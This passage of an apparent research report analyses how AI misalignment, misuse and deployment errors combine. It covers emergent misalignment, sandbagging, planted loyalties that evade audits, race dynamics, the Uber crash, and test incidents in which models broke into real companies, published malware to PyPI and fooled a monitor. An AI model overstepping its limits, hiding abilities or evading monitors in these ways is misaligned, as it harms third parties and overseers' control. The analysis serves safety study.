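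Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found some of the necessary skills but no sign of the motive. Anthropic's system card for the model (February 2026), the safety report published with it, describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. The review found no unexpected coherent goals, but the reviewer was another Claude model and could have missed goals it could not recognise. Once, in internal use, Opus 4.6 lacked the login it needed for a coding task and used an access token it had found, knowing that it belonged to somebody else. It was also significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when testers told it to.

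DeepMind's plan already includes defences that apply to this pathway. It treats the AI as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and monitoring, and aims to limit how many people can access the weights alone. These measures would hinder recruitment whichever side made first contact.

### Help that the model should have refused

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts their control experiment, in which the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the same vulnerable code was presented as material for a security course. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the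 effect, which seems to depend on the intent that the examples imply.

Later experiments have reproduced the effect with other models and other kinds of bad data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models on three datasets of risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each dataset, including models whose earlier training had given them much lower rates of misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies considerably from one test question to the next, so a short test could easily understate it.

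The cause appears to lie partly in the model before anyone fine-tunes it. The persona experiments found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that were involved whichever of four unrelated kinds of bad data it was trained on. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to a model that nobody had fine-tuned produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4 per cent. Because both interventions changed the behaviour, they are better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives weaker support from a single small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Three of the five most influential attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) were the same across three separate fine-tunes.

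A company could therefore produce a broadly misaligned model by accident, by fine-tuning on a batch of bad advice. But most of these experiments measure harm that a model volunteers to people who ask ordinary questions. A patient who receives dangerous medical advice this way is harmed by misalignment without any misuse. A bad actor needs a model that accepts harmful requests, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats as a related but distinct problem. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals without making a model broadly misaligned. The paper's benchmark reports refusals separately from eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and compares each harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one. The paper also notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. A high rate of emergent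 misalignment is thus only weak evidence that a model would be useful to a criminal.

Developers' own tests give more direct evidence. In a small pilot, Anthropic had an automated auditor, also a Claude model, test Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated desktop with a spreadsheet program and a word processor. In one case the auditor got Opus 4.6 to put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. In another, Opus 4.6 helped with the accounts of a group that the auditor strongly implied was a gang committing heinous crimes. Anthropic says the model's behaviour included "knowingly supporting—in small ways" efforts towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. Opus 4.5 gave similar results. Some of this behaviour was absent or much rarer in text-only conversations, and Anthropic infers that its standard alignment training probably works less well when a model uses a graphical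 interface.

No real criminal took part in the pilot, and Anthropic gives no rate for the behaviour. Mustard gas dates from the First World War, so a determined person might have found instructions elsewhere, and the model's help would then not have been necessary for any harm. Anthropic also found cases in real use, among conversations that users had rated or filters had flagged, in which a person gradually persuaded Claude to do things it would correctly have refused at the start. These were far more common than failures in the first few turns, but the sample was not random, so it doesn't show how often this happens overall.

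Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the mustard gas case is both misuse, because the simulated user deliberately asked for something harmful, and misalignment, because the model knowingly helped against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues add in a footnote that a model need not try to hide what it is doing to count as misaligned. On that reading, every misuse in which the model understands the request and complies is also misalignment. The break-ins at the Mexican government agencies are harder to classify, because Claude refused until the operator presented the work as penetration testing, and may then have misunderstood what it was doing.

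Anthropic's overall measure of misaligned behaviour similarly combines cooperation with human misuse and harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. The spreadsheet findings also appeared in a separate sabotage report. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), that report dealt largely with what models do without malicious human input. Anthropic called the risk it assessed there low but not negligible.

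### A low score that leaves the safeguards off

Some developers add safeguards against misuse only when capability tests show that a model needs them. A model that deliberately did badly on those tests could reach the public without the safeguards, and a criminal could later use the ability it had hidden, even if neither knew about the other. The harm requires both the deception and the misuse, because the low score hurts nobody by itself and the criminal would have run into the safeguards if the score had been accurate.

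In experiments, researchers have observed models deliberately underperforming, which they call sandbagging. So far there is only an argument that this behaviour has led, or would lead, to actual misuse.

The argument also depends on the model being able to tell a test from real use. A model that hides an ability from everyone is no use to a criminal, so it has to do badly for the evaluators and well for the criminal. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 can often tell the difference, even when it does not say so. The company found no sandbagging that would affect its decisions about safeguards. It did see scores fall modestly during training on two tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could not explain the drops, but does not believe that sandbagging caused them.

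A model that recognizes a test may also behave more safely in it without any plan to deceive anyone. Anthropic's study of Opus 4.6's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested modestly reduces the model's cooperation with misuse. The model would then look a little safer in tests than it is with real users. This affects its willingness to help rather than its ability, but could also lead a developer to choose weaker safeguards than the model requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

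A model that hides nothing can also score low if evaluators give it poor tools or too little time, or if its safety training makes it refuse the test tasks. To get around refusals, developers sometimes test a version with reduced safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes doing this for simulated influence campaigns. If a criminal later exploited an ability that the tests had missed, an investigator would struggle to tell whether the model had hidden it or the evaluators had failed to find it. The failure would combine misalignment and misuse only if the model had hidden the ability.

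### Loyalty to one person

A person with access to a model's training could also train it to secretly serve them. The model would behave normally for everyone else, but it might leak documents or drop its usual refusals for that person.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard misuse by designers as the most straightforward scenario, because designers can give a model other goals using the same techniques that made it safe. The designers don't have to be malicious themselves, since a government, a corporation or a dictator might coerce them. The paper also mentions backdoors, which someone plants during training and the model might not be aware of. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues more generally that misuse can enable misalignment by corrupting training.

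In this pathway the misuse produces the misalignment. The insider's scheme fails unless the model cooperates later, and the model would have no such loyalty without the insider, so both are necessary. But unlike the shop's faulty lock and the thief, they are not independent, because preventing the insider's act would also prevent the misalignment. The case also fits DeepMind's definitions poorly, because they measure both misuse and misalignment against "the developer's" intent. If an employee plants the loyalty, the model does what one of its developers wanted, against the company's intent.

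The closest experimental evidence concerns open sabotage. Anthropic tried its automated audit on models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. In the audit, one model questions another in simulated situations. The auditing model can invent tool results and rewind the conversation to try something else. The audit identified the models trained for sabotage, but it needed a human reviewer because scores alone did not reliably separate them from models that were merely erratic.

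A loyalty that the model shows to only one person would be much harder to find. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 made around 100,000 queries from about 750 starting scenarios. If one query in a million triggered the hidden behaviour, and the queries were independent, the audit would have about a 10 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. A secret password could lower that chance almost to zero. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit is bound to miss some very rare failures, but its August *Risk Report* separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Outsiders have limited means of checking that claim because it concerns the company's own staff and systems.

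### Does alignment itself make misuse easier?

So far, better alignment would seem to reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some ways of achieving it may do the opposite. They are mainly concerned with AGI, and take an aligned system, as a first approximation, to be one that tries to do what its designers or users want. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Without alignment, people cannot get a powerful system to carry out their plans reliably, which makes catastrophic misuse extremely hard.
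2. Current alignment techniques are general tools that make a model follow whoever applies them or directs it.
3. Some of the people in that position will have bad aims.
4. Developers have no reliable way to stop them.

If all of these hold, the techniques that make a model controllable also make catastrophic misuse more likely.

Friederich argued in 2023 that this follows from the meaning of "aligned", since a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject his argument because designers could, in principle, align a system with the interests of everyone who matters morally, which would leave no outsiders for it to harm. They worry that in practice other people may be able to overwrite whatever target the designers choose. They also distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match people's goals at one moment, from dynamic alignment,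 in which the system keeps up as those goals change. Dynamic alignment gives better protection against a system that turns on its operators, but it also lets a malicious operator steer the system through a long and changing plan.

The claim that misuse requires alignment is more convincing for long plans than for single acts. A would-be dictator can't run a country through a system that ignores his orders, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that partial alignment might be enough for a catastrophe if the system were powerful. Models with emergent misalignment further complicate the claim, because they became more willing to give harmful advice as their alignment got worse.

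Since the paper appeared, evidence has grown that the same techniques can align or misalign a model. Representation engineering, for example, changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. The persona experiments used it to prevent misalignment in one model and induce it in another, so a saboteur could use the same method as a safety team. Anyone can type a prompt, but fine-tuning requires an interface that permits it, and altering internal activity usually requires the weights. Publishing the weights therefore removes most of the obstacles, although Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that it also helps independent safety researchers and may keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

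People with bad aims, including state actors, already misuse these models. It is less clear whether developers can stop them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in 2025 that no company had succeeded in preventing misuse, despite extensive efforts. Developers also surround their models with separate filters. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) for Claude Opus 5.5, whose cyber filters it temporarily set to block more than usual, though one may still exist. Because a filter can block a request without making the model any less obedient, developers can protect against malicious users without sacrificing alignment.

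The best reply to the argument is that the "designers or users" whose wishes a model should follow want opposite things in a case of misuse. A model aligned with a developer who forbids weapons work will refuse a user who asks for it, so the user succeeds only where the alignment has failed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that companies train their models to be harmless as well as helpful and honest, and they call harmlessness a "counterweight". But they answer that a model without enough training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with. That is probably true, but they are comparing an aligned model with one that few people would want to use. In practice, developers decide how much harmlessness to train in alongside the helpfulness.

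Results from two Claude models suggest that more helpful models sometimes, but not always, give more help to bad actors. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards. It helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often, as a tradeoff between helpfulness and refusal would predict. With Opus 4.6, however, Anthropic cut refusals of reasonable AI safety research from around 60 per cent to 14 per cent, while the model's overall cooperation with misuse stayed comparable to that of the best recent models. A developer can apparently make a model more helpful in one area without making it more helpful to criminals in general. Neither result isolates the effect of an alignment technique, because many other things change from one model to the next.

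The reply fails when the designers are the bad actors, because a model that follows its developers' wishes offers no protection against them. To resist, it would have to disobey them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that such disobedience conflicts with corrigibility, a common aim of safety research, which means keeping a system open to correction by people outside it. The conflict already affects Anthropic's audit of its models, which counts unprompted whistleblowing as a concerning behaviour. An employer would find it harder to misuse a model that reports crimes, but such a model also takes drastic action on its own judgement, which may be wrong.

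So the tradeoff is weakest for users and strongest for designers, the group that could build in hidden loyalties. Better training can do little to stop a person who controls the training. This is one reason Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung emphasize governance. Slowing the race between developers or requiring outside risk assessments before release, for example, could reduce both misuse and misalignment.

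### Are misuse and misalignment still separate mechanisms?

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that misalignment and harmful human use should be kept separate because they need not have the same causes or require the same safeguards. They say the interaction between the two does not justify combining them into a single equation for risk. People can misuse a system that works exactly as its makers intended, and a misaligned system can do harm without any malicious person involved.

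*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) complicates this view a little by arguing that models produce different types of harmful response through a shared mechanism. Its experiments on emergent misalignment also support this. The researchers used one kind of bad training data to identify a small set of weights, then removed those weights before fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment, often even when the fine-tuning used a different kind of bad data. If the weights used to answer a criminal's request overlap with those behind emergent misalignment, one fix might help against both. But "mechanism" here means a set of weights, whereas for Sienicki and Sienicki it includes the people involved. A criminal's intent and a training flaw would remain separate causes even if both acted through the same weights.

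The view is right that misuse and misalignment need different remedies. Closing a malicious user's account does not stop a misaligned model from trying to escape, and an alignment audit cannot reveal who will use a model after its release. Keeping the causes separate also makes it possible to ask whether either would have been enough alone, which distinguishes recruitment from plain theft.

However, even when misalignment and misuse have separate causes, the safeguards against them may not be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a hundred is seriously misaligned and one in a hundred is released without the misuse safeguards it needs. If these failures are independent, they coincide in one model in 10,000. But if every misaligned model fakes a low score, and the low score leads to the safeguards being left off, they coincide in one model in a hundred. Shah and colleagues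 suggest combining the safeguards from each area, and say future work should consider safeguards specific to combinations. The combined safeguards seem a reasonable defence against recruitment, but they would protect much less against deliberate underperformance, because the model's misalignment would have prevented the misuse safeguards from being put in place.

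## When does an ordinary deployment error become a structural failure?

Safeguards can also fail together when no model is hiding anything and nobody intends harm. Someone sets up a machine wrongly or skips a check, perhaps under pressure to work fast, like a courier who speeds because his firm pays by the parcel. One company's mistake can affect a whole industry if many firms depend on that company.

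### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

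The US National Transportation Safety Board completed its inquiry nine months after that article appeared. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two braking systems, and Uber gave a different reason for limiting each.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber both considered the two systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber's software could also brake hard, but it waited one second after detecting an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking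 hard to soften the impact. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

The claim that the car detected the woman in time is true only of its radar, which picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. The commentators who blamed the vision system were therefore partly right. Volvo's brake might still have saved her. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the real crash.

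The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor supervision, and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB blamed all three failures on Uber's inadequate safety culture. The pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed, as did Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB did not mention competition in its statement of probable cause.

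None of this refutes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument. An engineer can worry about false alarms both because they are dangerous and because they look bad in front of a new boss. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's automatic braking available while Uber's own software was driving, so the company could solve the incompatibility. Pressure to show progress may explain why it had not done so earlier, but that is a guess about motives.

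The evidence about how Uber ran its tests is stronger. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones, and had no dedicated safety manager. An attentive operator would probably have avoided this crash or made it less severe. But Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and the NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so dismissing this operator, like dismissing the courier, would have achieved little.

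But Uber could have changed these arrangements on its own, and after the crash it put a second operator back in the car. The crash therefore had an organisational cause behind the individual one. It is harder to tell from a single crash whether competition would have pushed any other company into the same position.

### How a race reduces everyone's precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition could reduce safety at every company at once. In its model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. When *μ* is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by reducing safety.

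The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The paper calls *e* enmity, and it ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all of them have chosen the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it can expect to gain *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of a disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so it can expect to lose *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

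*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. It applies when *μ* is smaller than *en*. When *μ* is above *en*, every team takes full precautions.

The paper also analyzes the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
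|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely, and the race is safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins. It takes full precautions if its lead over the second team is at least *e*, the level of enmity, and fewer as the lead shrinks below that.

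The rule about numbers has one exception. Adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. Weak teams cut the most corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the formulas give a 3 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five.

The model also clearly illustrates Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test. With maximum enmity and no information, each of the five teams chooses a safety level of 0.2. If one team switches to complete safety and the others don't react, it wins about six races in 100,000. The chance of disaster stays at 80 per cent, to within a hundredth of a percentage point, because a less cautious team almost always wins instead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them or reaching agreements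 that let all of them slow down.

Unlike the teams in the model, real companies compete in many markets over many years, and a careless company can lose customers or face a lawsuit without causing a disaster for everyone. The teams also choose their level of safety. Companies don't choose to set up machines wrongly, but they do choose how much time to spend checking them, and the model applies to that choice. It could explain why many companies might check too little, but it isn't evidence that a particular company did.

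### How a shared supplier copies an error

Competition makes errors more likely at each company, but the companies still make them separately. A shared supplier can pass the same error to all of its customers on the same day. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly separate systems fail together because they share a part, a supplier or an assumption.

Suppose that four firms each have a 5 per cent chance of making a serious setup error in a given year. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four err in the same year is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. But suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from a supplier that all four use. The supplier has a 2.5 per cent chance of failing each year, and its failure causes an error at every firm. All four then err together about one year in 40, roughly 4,000 times as often as when their errors were independent.

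Each firm's own risk is still 5 per cent, so none of them would notice the change in its own record. The chance that at least one firm errs falls from about 19 per cent to about 12 per cent, because errors now tend to happen together. A regulator who counted incident-free years would conclude that the industry had become safer.

Sharing a supplier can still be sensible. A specialist may make far fewer errors than firms would on their own, and once one customer discovers a fault, the supplier can warn the others. But firms that share a supplier can't treat one another's good records as independent evidence that its work is sound.

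### The Irregular incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers learned that they had shared an error of this kind. Irregular, a security company, had built and run capture-the-flag cybersecurity tests for them, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text, the flag. Some of the test environments were open to the real internet, and models used the connection to break into real organisations.

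Anthropic found its cases by reviewing its own records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day the review began, and by the next day had identified six runs, which made up three incidents. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Six runs are about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, but to calculate a failure rate, Anthropic would have to divide by the number of runs that really had an open connection.

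In all six runs, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models ran without the filters Anthropic puts around its released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website's domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked it instead. It extracted login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

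In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 read setup instructions that named a software package nobody had published. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install code. To open an account it needed an email address, and to get the email address it needed a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for the number, then found an email provider it could use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from the scanner to get further into that company's systems.

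In the third case, an internal research model also couldn't reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had no connection with the exercise.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it failed to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious. It published the results on 9 September, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026).

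Anthropic told Irregular about the first three incidents on 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI, Irregular notified it of an incident in the same kind of exercise. As in the earlier incidents, OpenAI's models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI describes a fictional target whose name happened to match a real domain. The model exploited the real website. In early August, Meta also confirmed an incident involving Irregular.

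An Irregular spokesperson called the three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The spokesperson declined to say whether "issues" meant faulty setups or undisclosed break-ins. Irregular also would not say whether other clients were affected, because its investigation was continuing. It was preparing a paper on how to contain such tests safely.

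The spokesperson also stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment or carried out "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin objects that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of how far Claude went to upload its package. The spokesperson's description is fair about the techniques, since the break-ins relied on weak passwords and other basic flaws, but it plays down the persistence and several changes of plan it took to open the PyPI account.

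In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning treated the real systems as simulated. By September it had concluded that this judgment relied too much on what the model wrote. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two forms of misalignment: recklessness and reasoning biased towards finishing the task. It also maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

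### What kind of failure was it?

The incidents were a common-cause failure. Competing developers bought tests from the same company, and those tests had the same fault. If Anthropic had checked its own connections in January, it would have protected its own runs, but OpenAI's and Meta's could still have gone ahead with the fault unless someone had warned those companies.

However, the case fails the 2019 test for a structural risk because Irregular, a single actor, could have prevented all of the incidents by closing the connection. The structural part is that one company does this work for multiple developers. If another company replaced Irregular and served the same developers, its first serious error would also reach all of them. Anthropic uses outside testers because they offer more varied environments than it could build alone and an independent view of its models. A developer that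 did all its own testing would avoid sharing a fault with other developers, but it would lose that independent view.

The break-ins also depended on more than the open connection. In at least two of the incidents, the model searched elsewhere because it could not reach its intended target, and in one of them the target's name led it to a real company. Nobody watched the runs live, though each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which would have given a monitor plenty of time to raise an alarm. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. These are ordinary oversights, and correcting any one of several might have limited the damage.

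### Did competition cause the error?

Competition could explain why so many people failed to check, but a shared supplier can also make a mistake in an industry with little competitive pressure. In its July account, Anthropic blames a misunderstanding, inadequate validation and a lack of live monitoring. An investigator would need more evidence to show that competition caused these, such as a message in which someone skips the check to meet a release date. METR may find evidence either way, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

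There is some evidence of haste at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month from April and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says these measures left out testing, especially outside testing.

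A company under competitive pressure might well fall behind in this way, but so might any fast-growing company. And these were Anthropic's training environments, not Irregular's tests.

Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no products to sell. It created fake online personas and sent phishing emails to real developers. This suggests that such incidents can happen even when the tester is not under commercial pressure. The comparison is imperfect because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, and because a competing company had built the model.

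Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is better evidence that competition affects safety decisions. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the race model with public capabilities, in which the leader's precautions depend on how far it is ahead of the second team. But the change can't have caused the first of the Irregular incidents, which happened in January.

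Both leading developers then slowed down. In the summer Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for its partners, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

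These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model, in which a company never slows down unless an agreement also binds its rivals, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Most were partial, and several lasted only weeks. They also followed incidents that were already public, when carrying on as before would have had its own disadvantages. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at about the same time, so neither gained much of an advantage over the other. The February change concerned a harder case, in which a company sees a danger before anyone has been hurt and its rivals keep going. The events of August and September did not test what Anthropic would do in that case.

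Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, where safety comes before speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, which is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It says the second kind needs coordination between governments and industry, and it wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for this as soon as possible. Any company would prefer its rivals to slow down too, so this position alone is weak evidence that competition limits how much caution Anthropic will exercise on its own. Together with the February change, it makes a reasonable case. It remains unproven that this competition led to an open connection in Irregular's test environments.

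### Do different models make the same errors?

Developers with different suppliers may still share a weakness if their models tend to fail in the same situations. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models that picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies, so buying from two suppliers may protect a customer less than it appears to.

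The Irregular cases offer similar evidence, though answering benchmark questions is very different from breaking into a website. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each attacked a real website because its name matched a fictional target's. The descriptions are similar enough that both incidents may have come from the same exercise. Two incidents can't show how often this would happen, and any model might struggle with a false statement about its surroundings and a misleading name.

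Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation, using a task with no legitimate solution and an automated auditor that tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce. A misleading setup is thus a hazard for all three models, but their responses to it differ a good deal.

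The most worrying result is that a monitor relied on the same false claim as the model it was supposed to check. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, would have caught the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and showed the monitor the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Other monitors, built to block escape attempts as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

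### Would ordinary safety engineering be enough?

In DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues worry less about mistakes than about misuse or misalignment. They argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, already keeps severe harm from human mistakes rare and should work about as well on AI mistakes. They therefore consider severe harm from AI mistakes unlikely, and think good practice can make it even less likely.

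The Irregular incidents support part of this argument. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers are mostly ordinary engineering precautions, and none requires a scientific advance. Testers should block internet access by default and verify this before every test, make sure that the exercise has a solution, and monitor each run as it happens. One rule is particular to language models. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than only saying that there is no access. If someone has left the connection open, that statement is false, but the instruction still applies.

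The harm was also limited. Strangers' code ran on 15 systems and several organisations lost data. This was serious for those affected, but well short of the severe harm that DeepMind's plan addresses, so the incidents don't show that Shah and colleagues are wrong about how likely severe harm is.

They do expose a condition on which the argument depends: the extra layers of protection used in safety engineering help most when they fail for different reasons. In Irregular's tests, Anthropic removed its usual filters and did without live monitoring because it assumed the environment was sealed. The model's prompt included the same assumption. It was false, which left very little to stop an attack, and Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. Uber had made a similar error. It switched off Volvo's automatic braking, limited its own and removed the second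 operator. Each decision made safety depend more on the remaining operator, who was watching her phone.

Competition also gives companies good reason to remove redundant checks, which take time and seem wasteful until they are needed. Standard engineering can make severe harm from mistakes unlikely if companies keep paying for checks that rarely find anything and don't all buy them from the same supplier.

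## How are real incidents with several causes classified, and do classifiers agree?

The categories can be applied to three real incidents from 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Later that month, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted strangers on the internet. In October, agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, another research organisation. Like the Irregular break-ins, all three happened during tests, so the testers had records of what the agents did. Even so, the people involved give different accounts of the cause.

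### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI left out the filters and standing instructions used in its products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

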